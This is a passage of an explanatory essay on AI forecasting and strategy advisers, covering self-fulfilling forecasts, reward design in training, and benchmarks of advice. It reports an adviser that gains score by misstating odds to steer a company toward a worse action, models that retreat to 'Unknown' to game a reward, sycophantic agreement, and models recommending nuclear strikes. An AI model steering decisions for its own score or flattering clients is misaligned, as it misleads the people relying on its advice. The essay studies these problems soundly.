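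The rule can also omit possibilities the reader would want to know about. Heitzig's founder has a baseline of 40%, and the smallest set covers only values from 10% to 40%, with gaps, so she would not learn that 90% was also possible. Heitzig offers a more even-handed version that includes every self-fulfilling value. For the founder, that means reporting a range of 10% to 90%, which is accurate but nearly useless unless someone explains what makes the difference between the two ends.

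Both versions require the adviser to know how people would react to ranges it never announces, but it can observe only their reaction to the range it does announce. The result about ranges also does not cover self-defeating forecasts, where announcing a higher probability lowers the true one. The proposal is more convincing as a safeguard against hidden steering by a very capable system than as a format for a board paper.

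### When a private forecast changes anything

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public forecasts from private ones, which they assumed had no effect on events. Most of a company's forecasts are private in this sense. If a small battery maker asks its adviser about national demand for electric cars and tells nobody the answer, demand will be about the same whatever the adviser predicts.

A forecast about the company's own project can affect the outcome even if it never leaves the boardroom. A board that hears that a new plant has a 30% chance of success may give it a smaller budget and a less experienced manager, both of which make failure more likely. A board that hears 80% may do the opposite. The company may also share its forecasts with outsiders, such as a bank to get a loan or a supplier to get a discount.

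A rough test is how much the event's true chance would change if the forecast rose from 0% to 100%, which is the forecast's influence. Bounds derived by Oesterheld and colleagues imply that a forecaster seeking the best Brier score on a yes-or-no question will misstate the true chance by at most this influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. With an influence of five percentage points, the error can't exceed 2.5 points, which is small compared with ordinary forecasting errors, so the company can ignore it. With an influence of 60 points, as in the first battery example, the error could reach 30 points, though in that example it is 20.

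Many private forecasts can together have the same effect as a public one if they agree. Ding and Guo (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models predict all 104 matches, and in 92% of them all four chose the same most likely result. If five battery makers could each shift the market by five points and their advisers gave them the same forecast, together they could shift it by around 25 points, though each company would think its own forecast harmless.

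Agreement is easy to find in football forecasts because many matches have a clear favourite. The models also acted differently on similar forecasts, and their betting returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%. Companies with the same forecast may also make different decisions. But an adviser that predicts high demand should at least ask how many competitors have probably received the same prediction, and what would happen if they all built to meet it.

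### Plans and scenarios have effects too

An optimised plan depends on probabilities that the plan itself may change, even if it doesn't state them. The battery maker's table uses the same chances of high, medium and low demand for every option. Suppose the full plant adds so much supply that rivals cut their prices, which moves some of the probability from high demand to low demand. If only the full plant has this effect, a shift of just over four percentage points is enough to make the half plant better.

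The remedy is to estimate the odds separately for each plan. An adviser that uses the same odds for every plan assumes that the organisation is too small to affect them. This is often true of a small manufacturer, but rarely of a government. For example, a ministry that announces a subsidy for batteries changes demand on the day of the announcement.

Scenarios have no probabilities to score, so an adviser can't improve a forecasting record by steering readers towards one of them. Scenarios still influence people, as the workshops with transport specialists showed. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that forecasts can become self-fulfilling through decision-makers, markets and public sentiment, and a vivid story can influence all three without giving a probability.

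Scenarios do have one clear advantage when any of several futures would come true if people expected it, because each story can describe the expectations that produce its outcome. In one story about the battery standard, carmakers expect others to adopt it, so they order the equipment and prove one another right. In another, each waits for the others and the standard fails. From these stories, the board can see that the outcome depends on confidence, and that it might change the outcome by getting two large carmakers to commit early. A single forecast of 20% or 80% would not show this, even though either could be correct.

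### When a self-fulfilling forecast is welcome

Some self-fulfilling forecasts help everyone who acts on them. If all carmakers would save money by sharing a battery standard, but each is waiting for the others to adopt it, a credible forecast that they all will can persuade them to go ahead. The forecast works without deceiving anyone, and it remains true after everyone has read it. By contrast, a forecast that raises a share price without improving the company's earnings harms the last buyers, who will lose money when the price falls.

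Self-defeating forecasts can be just as welcome. In Levmore's example, a teacher warns a student that they are likely to fail, and the student then studies harder and passes. The warning was useful, but it makes the teacher look like a poor forecaster. Forecasters who worry about their reputations may therefore give fewer warnings than they should. Levmore suggests stating both possibilities. The teacher could say that the student will probably fail without more study but is far more likely to pass with another 50 hours of it. An AI adviser can do the same by forecasting what will happen if the company does nothing and what will happen if it responds.

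When two honest forecasts lead to very different results, someone still has to choose between them. In the bank example, few people would object if the newspaper published 10% instead of 90%. Most cases are less clear. A forecast that brings about a new battery standard may help carmakers and ruin the company that makes the old kind, and that company had no say in the choice. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that performative systems place new responsibilities on developers, on the organisations that use them and on regulators. They also argue that researchers have given these responsibilities far less attention than bias and discrimination.

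*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating prediction from choice. The predictor would estimate what would happen after each possible announcement, and its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. Ordinary software would then choose among the fixed points, the announcements that would still be correct after being made. It would use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the announcement with the lower predicted risk of harm. If no fixed point exists, the software could choose the announcement that comes closest to being correct.

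The design is mainly theoretical, and writing down the criteria doesn't make them fair. But a company can use the basic idea now by asking its adviser how likely success would be if the adviser announced a 20%, 50% or 80% chance. If the three answers are nearly equal, the announcement has little effect on the outcome, and the directors can treat the forecast like any other. If the answers differ widely, the directors should see all three before anyone publishes a number, because choosing what to announce is then part of the strategy, and they are accountable for it.

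## Training an adviser to frame the future well

An adviser's habits come largely from its training. A developer starts with a model that can already write forecasts, plans and scenarios, and usually applies reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a person or program scores them, and software adjusts the model to make answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely. After many thousands of questions, the adviser presents the future in the ways that earned high scores.

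The scores can depend on whether forecasts came true, whether people liked the advice, how decisions turned out, or how closely an answer followed written principles.

### Learning from questions that have resolved

Developers can score a model's forecasts most reliably on events that happened after its training data ended. A model whose training data ended in April 2025, for example, can't have learned who became Ukraine's prime minister that July, but the developer can look it up. The developer gives the model only news from before the forecast date, asks for a probability, and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

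In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 written by software. On 1,265 later questions, its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 when they combined seven runs. OpenAI's o1, probably a far larger model, scored 0.202, and the market's prices scored 0.151.

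*Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained a model to combine forecasts with scenarios. For questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?", the model describes several ways the event could come about and gives each a weight and a spread of likely dates. A program then adds them up to get one probability. Training on about 10,000 questions raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. That put it level with the best general models in the comparison. Without the company's research and scenario tools, training added three points instead of seven.

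Most of these projects give the model a fixed bundle of news. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, also trained the model to search for its own evidence, and had it forecast each event on several dates before the outcome. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, on the version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2. To find out what had improved, they gave the same articles to the model before and after training, and the trained version scored about 0.06 better. Replacing the articles the original version had found with those the trained version had found improved a model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Training therefore improved the model's judgement of evidence more than its searches.

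Training data need careful cleaning. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote questions from news articles, and over 40% of the questions the researchers selected contained the answer. Training on such questions made the forecaster worse. The researchers kept 7% of about 745,000 candidate questions.

### How a good score can teach bad probabilities

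A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts, but the training software can undo this. GRPO, a common training method, compares each forecast's score with the average for a group of forecasts on the same question, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The division keeps the adjustments at a similar size across questions.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 80%. A small change in the forecast affects the Brier score four times as much if the event fails to happen as it does if the event happens. That difference discourages overconfidence, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. If *q* is the true chance and *p* is the model's usual forecast, the formula in *AlphaBet* implies that training pulls the forecast towards odds of about

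*q*/(1 − *q*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With both at 80%, the odds are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, which is a forecast of 94%. Once the model's forecast is 94%, it is pulled towards 64 to 1, or more than 98%, so a forecaster that started out correct drifts towards certainty.

Experiments show the same drift. When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, although some of the answers then contained gibberish. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) also found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO made models highly overconfident, while two other training methods left them well calibrated. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, the division made the probabilities worse, but the outcome the model rated most likely was right about as often, so a developer who tracks only the share of correct answers would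 miss the problem.

The choice of reward also affects whether an adviser mentions unlikely possibilities. Chandak and colleagues asked open questions, such as which company a government would invest in, and had the model give one answer and its probability. When they rewarded only correct answers, the probabilities became less useful than having none. When the reward was only a version of the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time.

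Under that version, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average if the model states *p* as its confidence, and "Unknown" with zero confidence earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns only 0.01 on average, which gives the model little incentive to look for one. Adding one point for a correct answer raises the average to *p* + *p*², or 0.11 for the same guess. The model still does best by stating its true probability, because the extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence. With this combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. An adviser meant to warn a board about surprises needs some reward of this kind.

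### The pull towards short, tidy questions

A developer who trains an adviser on outcomes can get them soonest from questions that resolve within days or weeks. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trained on live questions for eight consecutive days and improved at forecasting. The longest horizon that Ye and colleagues report separately is "beyond 14 days". Chandak and colleagues used only questions with short answers, mostly one to three words, that a news article could settle. They left out long written forecasts, the form most strategic advice takes, because it isn't clear how to grade them.

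There is some evidence that the skill carries over to longer horizons. Training on several dates per event helped Ye and colleagues' model most on its earliest forecasts, though this version also had almost four times as many training examples as the single-date one. Chandak and colleagues found that their model's predictions about events up to 2028 became more consistent with one another, which tends to go with accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

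Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, propose using later forecasts as provisional answers. If the battery maker's adviser predicts in 2026 whether a plant will be profitable in 2032, the developer could score that prediction in 2028 against a better-informed one. This would also work for vague questions, such as whether a technology has improved education. But the later forecast may share the earlier one's mistakes, so the adviser could learn to predict its own later forecasts instead of what actually happens.

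Training is harder still for rare events such as presidential elections, because a model has few similar results to learn from. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise what happened. For strategic questions, the only evidence is often an explanation that fits one famous success.

### What people's approval rewards

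Developers also train models on people's preferences. Raters see two answers and choose one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. This method works for questions that will never be settled, and it can teach an adviser to be clear and relevant. But raters judge a ten-year plan in minutes, so they can reward only the qualities they notice in that time.

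Even a mild preference among raters can have a large effect on the trained model. Suppose raters choose a confident single plan over an equally good answer with caveats 60% of the time. In the usual statistical model of such choices, the reward gap between the two styles is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, full training multiplies the odds of the confident style by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that began by using both styles equally would then use the confident one 98% of the time.

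Training on people's approval also rewards agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people, and models trained on their preferences, sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that limited flattery.

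*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) looked for the same weakness in business advice. It used 30 management scenarios to test how four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, responded to flawed instructions from a manager. Some models challenged the false assumptions, while others tended to go along with them. The study tested finished models, so it can't show which part of their training caused this difference.

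Ozturk Birim and colleagues also had people clear up ambiguities in the scenarios before the models gave their advice. This improved the advice at every level of management, and helped most with keeping to the stated constraints. If a director asks an adviser to make the case for a full plant "given that cell prices won't fall", a good adviser should question that assumption first. A developer can reward this by having raters score answers to deliberately flawed requests, with the flaw marked only for the raters.

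### Why accuracy misleads when advice picks the action

Rewarding forecast accuracy can encourage bad advice, even though it seems safer than rewarding approval. In the earlier hospital example, the adviser scored better by steering doctors towards a bad, predictable result. The same problem arises when a company follows its adviser's forecasts and can score only the forecast for the action it takes. Suppose action A has a 60% chance of success and action B has a 10% chance. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B. The adviser therefore gains by claiming that A has only a 5% chance, because the company then chooses B and never finds out that the forecast for A was false.

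Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem extends beyond the Brier score. As *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) restates the theorem, no symmetric scoring rule reliably rewards honesty if the company always takes the action with the highest forecast. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so an honest adviser expects the same score from an action with a 10% chance of success as from one with a 90% chance.

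The incentive can be even worse in a decision market, where forecasters take turns revising shared estimates for each action and earn a reward for improving them. Suppose the current estimates are 55% for A and 50% for B, and one forecaster knows that the true chances are 60% and 10%. If the company chooses A, correcting the estimate for A improves the expected Brier score by only 0.05² = 0.0025. If it chooses B, correcting the estimate for B improves the score by 0.4² = 0.16. The forecaster therefore does best by lowering the estimate for A to 9% and the estimate for B to 10%, so that the company chooses B, the worse action, and the forecaster earns the larger reward.

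One solution is for the company to choose at random sometimes. Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) that an adviser has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if each action has some chance of being chosen. The company divides each score by the probability of taking that action. If it takes A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, the adviser's expected total is 0.95 × (0.24 ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09 ÷ 0.05) = 0.33. The total would be the same if the company favoured B, so the adviser gains nothing by steering the choice.

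Choosing at random to keep an adviser honest is practical for a website picking between two advertisements, but hardly for a board deciding which factory to build. If the battery maker took each of its two less valuable options 2.5% of the time, the expected cost would be about 2.6 million. It would also have to multiply the adviser's score by 40 on those rare occasions, which would make training very noisy.

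### Giving the adviser a share in the result

A company that wants only a good recommendation can instead reward the adviser according to the result. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that every rule that works for a single adviser amounts to giving or selling it shares in the project. Suppose each share pays 1 if the project succeeds, and the price rises steadily from zero as the adviser buys more. An adviser that reports probability *q* gets *q* shares for a total price of *q*²/2. If the true chance of success is *p*, its expected reward is *pq* − *q*²/2, which is highest when *q* equals *p*.

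| | Chance of success | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected reward from shares (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 60% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Action B | 10% | 0.09 | 0.005 |

The adviser now does best by recommending A and reporting its chance honestly. The developer can use the same formula as a training reward, so an AI system doesn't need real shares.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, along with an honest recommendation, the method can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the outcome, its expected value to the company. Suppose the battery maker's adviser recommends the half plant, but reports the chances of high, medium and low demand as 32.5%, 62.5% and 5% instead of the true 50%, 30% and 20%. The plant's average payoff would still be 92 million, so the adviser's expected reward would not change, but the board would think a loss was only a quarter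 as likely as it really was. Rewarding the adviser for getting that chance right would give it a reason to prefer plans with predictable results, even when those results are bad.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also warn against letting any adviser profit when the project fails. This matters for companies that ask a second AI system to argue against every plan. If the critic is rewarded for correct criticism and can also influence the choice, it gains when the company chooses a plan that is likely to fail.

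The supplier may also have a stake in the client's decision. For example, an AI company that also sells factory software might earn more if the battery maker built the full plant. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, designs scoring rules for advisers who benefit directly from certain decisions. The rule has to offset the adviser's benefit, so the client needs to know about that benefit.

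Results are also a very noisy signal. In the battery maker's table, the full plant beats the half plant by 23 million on average, but the payoffs vary so much that about 420 companies would have to build each kind before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance. *Beyond Self-Resolution* mentions scoring outcomes that become known before the decision as one way to avoid the incentive problem. The fifty short forecasts suggested earlier for testing an adviser would work for this, because the board would know the answers before it chose a plant.

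### Rewarding an adviser for showing what matters

An adviser can give honest probabilities and still mislead by grouping outcomes. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) give the example of a company that is deciding whether to replace its software and values four possible results at 10, 9, 5 and 0.

| Result | Value | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds target | 10 | 5% | 45% |
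| Meets target | 9 | 65% | 30% |
| Minor failure | 5 | 25% | 5% |
| Major failure | 0 | 5% | 20% |

If the adviser reports all four results, the old software is worth 7.6 on average and the new software 7.45, so the company keeps the old. If the adviser reports only "success" and "failure", and the company assumes that the results within each group are equally likely, the old software appears to be worth 7.4 and the new 7.75, so the company switches. Both reports are accurate, but the shorter one doesn't show that most of the new software's failures would be major.

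Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can always give a single adviser a strict incentive to report the simplest set of outcomes that still leads to the right decision. The simplest possible report is sometimes enough, and the company can't tell when it isn't. Their solution uses two advisers. The first groups the outcomes, and the second may split the groups further. Both have an incentive to keep the report simple, but if a split changes the company's decision, the second adviser gains a large reward and the first is penalised. The first therefore does best by giving the simplest report that leads to a decision no further detail would change.

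In the software example, a second adviser would win by separating major failures from minor ones. The method is promising for board papers because it rewards an adviser for leaving something out only when it doesn't matter. The proofs assume that both advisers know the same facts and how the company decides. Neither can win by mentioning a risk that both have missed, such as a supplier losing its export licence.

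### What the developers' principles ask for

Developers also write principles for how their models should behave. One model can compare another's draft answers with these principles, and training can then favour the drafts that fit them best. This method can be used on questions whose answers will never be known, and it doesn't depend on what a hurried rater likes. However, the adviser learns the grading model's interpretation of the principles, and that model may reward a few cautious phrases as if they showed calibration.

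Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should influence people only through legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and should respect their right to reach their own conclusions. The constitution also calls for frank assessments, even ones people may not want to hear, but it asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people.

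OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, gives much of the same guidance. It tells models to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does, to avoid flattery, and to give honest criticism. It also tells them not to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by selective emphasis. If a request seems to conflict with the user's wider goals, the model should raise the concern and leave the decision to the user.

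These principles rule out a slanted list of options or a forecast that hides its uncertainty. They don't specify whether a board with a ten-year decision should get a forecast, a plan or scenarios. People applying them can disagree about how strongly to recommend one option, because frankness can conflict with respect for the directors' own judgement. General principles also can't correct a habit the developer hasn't noticed, such as recommending whatever strategy is fashionable.

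### An illustrative rule for choosing the form

A developer or client could add a more specific rule. The one below is only an example, and its thresholds are a matter of judgement.

- If a question will resolve within a year and similar cases provide a base rate, give a probability.
- If the organisation can cheaply reverse a decision, recommend one option and name the result that should lead it to change course.
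- If a decision is hard to reverse but there is good evidence about similar ones, give a conditional forecast for every serious option, then recommend one.
- If a decision is hard to reverse and the evidence is poor, begin with a few scenarios and show how each option would fare. Then recommend one, with rough probabilities and the largest plausible loss.

The rule applies differently to each part of the battery maker's question. The adviser should give a probability that a large carmaker will order the rival's battery by December, such as the 22.5% in the earlier example, because the outcome will be known soon. If the company can pay a small fee to reserve land, the adviser should simply recommend doing so and state when to let the reservation lapse.

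Building the plant would be hard to reverse. Records exist of how other battery plants performed, but none cover a market where the rival's new battery succeeds. The adviser should therefore start with the three stories about demand and show what each plant would earn in each one. It could then recommend the half plant, put the chance of low demand at roughly 15–30%, and say plainly that the company could lose 80 million. If the rival's battery had already been on sale for five years, the third part of the rule would apply, and the adviser could go straight to conditional forecasts.

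Training could distort this rule too. Nobody can score a scenario as wrong, so an adviser that loses points for bad forecasts has an incentive to say the evidence is poor on every hard question, much as Chandak and colleagues' model fell back on answering "Unknown". To prevent this, the developer could require every set of scenarios to include several forecasts that resolve within a year, and score those. A separate grader could also decide how good the evidence is without seeing the adviser's answer.

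## Testing how an adviser frames the future

An adviser could predict demand as well as any superforecaster and still hand the board a single plan with the possible losses in an appendix. Forecasting benchmarks such as ForecastBench can't detect this, because they score only probabilities. A test of framing also has to check whether the adviser's forecasts agree with one another, whether its scenarios are distinct and cover enough of what could happen, whether it tells clients what they hope to hear, and whether it mentions the best option it rejected. It then has to measure how the advice affects its readers.

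### Do the forecasts fit together?

If an adviser gives a rival's factory a 50% chance of opening by 2030 and a 60% chance of not opening by then, a tester can tell immediately that at least one of the numbers is wrong. The tester should ask the two questions in separate conversations so that the adviser can't adjust one answer to match the other.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned ten rules of this kind into automatic tests. One rule is that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Another is that the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second if the first happens, equals the chance of both. They measured each violation by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If the adviser gives an event the chance *a* and its opposite the chance *b*, the measure is

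−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% add up to ten points more than 100% and score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to ten points less than 100%, but they score 0.057 because errors near certainty are more profitable to bet against.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, failed the test of opposites more than half the time. Forecasters that did well on the conditional test tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the test of opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so passing it is weak evidence of accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the test of opposites but fails the conditional test, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. A tester should therefore use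 several rules together.

Developers can also remove inconsistencies without improving the forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 forecast clusters of related questions, then compared ways of reconciling the answers. Asking a language model to reconcile them made the forecasts perfectly consistent but worsened the Brier score by 4%. Their method instead trains a small model to read the reasoning behind every forecast in the cluster. It removed 82–90% of the inconsistency, depending on the rule, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

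Some inconsistency is random variation. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven current models for the chance of an event, the chance of each possible hidden cause, and the chance of the event given each cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct forecast of the event differed from the forecast implied by the other answers by less than two percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger gaps, equal to about 6.5 points for a forecast near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly changed when Potash reworded the question, so averaging several answers would help, but Gemini's tended to persist. In every model, answers with large gaps were further from the truth, so a company can use the gaps to decide which forecasts to check by hand.

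An adviser that can present the future in several forms should also be checked for consistency between them. The battery maker could ask for a forecast, a plan and a set of scenarios in three separate conversations, then compare what each implies about the chance of low demand. If the forecast gives low demand a 20% chance but the plan's budget makes sense only if the chance is below 5%, the board would get different advice depending on which form it asked for.

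### Are the scenarios distinct, and do they cover enough?

To test coverage, the tester can ask people who haven't read the adviser's scenarios to list 20 developments that would seriously affect the company, then count how many appear in at least one scenario. As with the Bank of England's coverage check, the standard of comparison has to be independent of the adviser.

Vague stories pass this test too easily, since a story like "the market is disrupted" fits almost any development. Two judges should therefore independently match each development to a story. If they often pick different stories, the stories are too vague to count as covering what happened.

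Software can roughly measure how distinct texts are by turning each one into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used this method to check that its test questions varied. The average similarity between questions of the same type was between 0.02 and 0.05, out of a maximum of 1. The method suits scenarios less well, because every story about a battery company mentions cells and carmakers, and two stories with different wording can have the same consequences.

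Comparing how the options perform in each story is more useful to a board. In the battery maker's table, a different option is best at each level of demand, so each story could change the decision. A fourth story with nearly the same payoffs as one of the first three would add little, unless it gave the board different early signs to watch for.

### Reversing what the client hopes for

A tester can check for flattery by giving the adviser the same case file in three versions. In one, the chief executive hopes the analysis will support the full plant. In another, she hopes it will support waiting. The third doesn't mention her hopes. The estimated chance of low demand should be the same in all three, because her hopes don't affect carmakers. The recommendation should also be the same, unless one version also changes her goals, for example by adding that she can't accept a large loss.

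HumanAgencyBench, by Sturgeon and colleagues, tests how models handle both beliefs and goals, though in everyday conversations. It uses 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours that support a person's control over their own decisions. Another model scores the answers by deducting points for listed faults.

In the test of beliefs, the user writes a paragraph containing one false claim. The 25 models scored 39.6% on average, and most neither corrected the claim nor repeated it. In the test of goals, the user has an unusual preference, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional goal, such as earning more money. Models lose points for steering the user towards the conventional goal, and they scored 42.1% on average. Anthropic's models supported users' agency the most overall but scored lowest on this test, at 25.1%. A family firm that refuses to leave its home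 town, and underestimates the drawbacks of staying, needs an adviser that can accept the refusal and also point out the mistake.

Other parts of the benchmark are less suitable for judging a strategic adviser. One part scores models highly for declining to make an important decision for the user. The models typically expressed hesitation but still made a recommendation, which is often what a board needs.

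A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), also found relatively low scores for user agency, especially on not intruding into the user's own planning and on giving information in a way that preserves autonomy. On one planning measure no model passed, so that measure can't help a company choose between advisers. The researchers want to audit its scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

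### Advice to governments in a crisis

Foreign policy is one of the few fields where researchers have tested strategic recommendations directly, though rarely. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 that evaluated AI for statecraft. Seven of these used substitutes such as the board game Diplomacy. Governments may have better tests that they keep secret.

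Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, put 400 expert-written scenarios to seven models, inserting different countries' names to produce 66,473 questions. When the only choices were to use force or not, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the more aggressive models on these questions, but it mostly chose to threaten force once that became a third option. The advice therefore depended on the list of options as well as on the facts. The published version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), adds DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models.

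Much of the same team then built *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which also measures how stable a model's answers are. They asked eight models 9,514 questions based on 151 scenarios. They asked each question five times and shuffled the options every time, which gave about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model's five answers all agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

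A government that asked only once could therefore get either kind of advice by chance. But consistent advice is not necessarily safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The country receiving the advice affected the models' choices more than the wording did. Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

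A company would need about 440 answers to each version of the question to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 28% at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty answers per version would be enough to detect only a very large shift.

Another crisis study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), varied only the language. Nine models advised a fictional nuclear power in the last round of a crisis whose earlier rounds were fixed. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. They also describe *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which models led opposing states. Under pressure, those models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) is more reassuring because simple changes by the user made the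 advice less escalatory.

None of these studies can show which advice was right. The nuclear benchmark has no correct answers and no human experts for comparison. Pozniak and Sania suggest checking whether a set of policy options covers the main trade-offs, is legal, includes alternatives that don't escalate, and answers a critic's objections. Experts can judge all of these without knowing how the crisis would have ended.

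### Finding the option that came second

A tester can look for a missing alternative by ruling out the adviser's first choice. Suppose the adviser recommends building a half-size plant that could be expanded later. The tester repeats the request in 20 new conversations, adding that the only available site is too small for expansion. If the adviser now recommends renting capacity in 15 of them, renting was probably its second choice. The original report should have named that option, estimated its payoff and explained why the adviser ranked it lower. If the report compared the half-size plant only with waiting, it made the recommendation look stronger than it was. The added fact must not change how good the other options are, or the test will produce a new ranking instead of revealing the original one.

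Jensen and colleagues used a simpler check on their own list of options. They repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice and asked for an alternative. Models chose "None of the above" in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of answers in the other three subjects. In arms control, they rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Most of the alternatives resembled an existing option or combined several. When a board receives a paper listing three choices, it can ask its adviser whether to reject all three and what to do instead.

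### Counting the options people still consider

To measure narrowing, a tester can have each director privately divide 100 points among the options, before and after reading the advice, according to how likely they are to support each one. If an option's share of the points is *w*, the effective number of options is

exp(−Σ *w* ln *w*)

The sum inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. An option with no points adds nothing to the sum. Four options with equal weights give 4, and a single option with all the weight gives 1. Weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give about 3.6. Weights of 85%, 10%, 5% and 0% give about 1.7, so the directors are seriously considering fewer than two options, although three still have points.

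Narrowing the options is harmful only if the directors lose a good one. Suppose the battery maker also considers building the full plant at a more expensive site, which would earn 20 million less whatever the demand. Two boards start with the same weights and narrow their options by the same amount.

| | Full plant | Half plant | Wait | Full plant, expensive site | Effective number | Smallest worst-case regret available, in millions |
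|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 | 120 |
| Board A afterwards | 10% | 85% | 5% | 0% | 1.7 | 120 |
| Board B afterwards | 85% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 1.7 | 240 |

Board A has dropped a site that was worse in every case. Board B has dropped the half plant, which doubles its worst-case regret even if it makes the most cautious choice left. If Board B cared only about expected value, it would have lost nothing, because the full plant at the better site is still on its list. The tester therefore needs to know the board's goal before calling the dropped option a mistake.

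The measure also depends on how people count the options. Splitting the half plant into two nearly identical versions would raise the first figure from 3.6 to 4.7, so someone who doesn't know which advice the board received should merge duplicates first. Averages can hide disagreement. If half the directors give all their points to the full plant and half give all theirs to waiting, the board's average weights give an effective number of 2, but each director is considering only one option. A tester should therefore report the effective number for both the board and the individual directors.

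### A trial of the four forms

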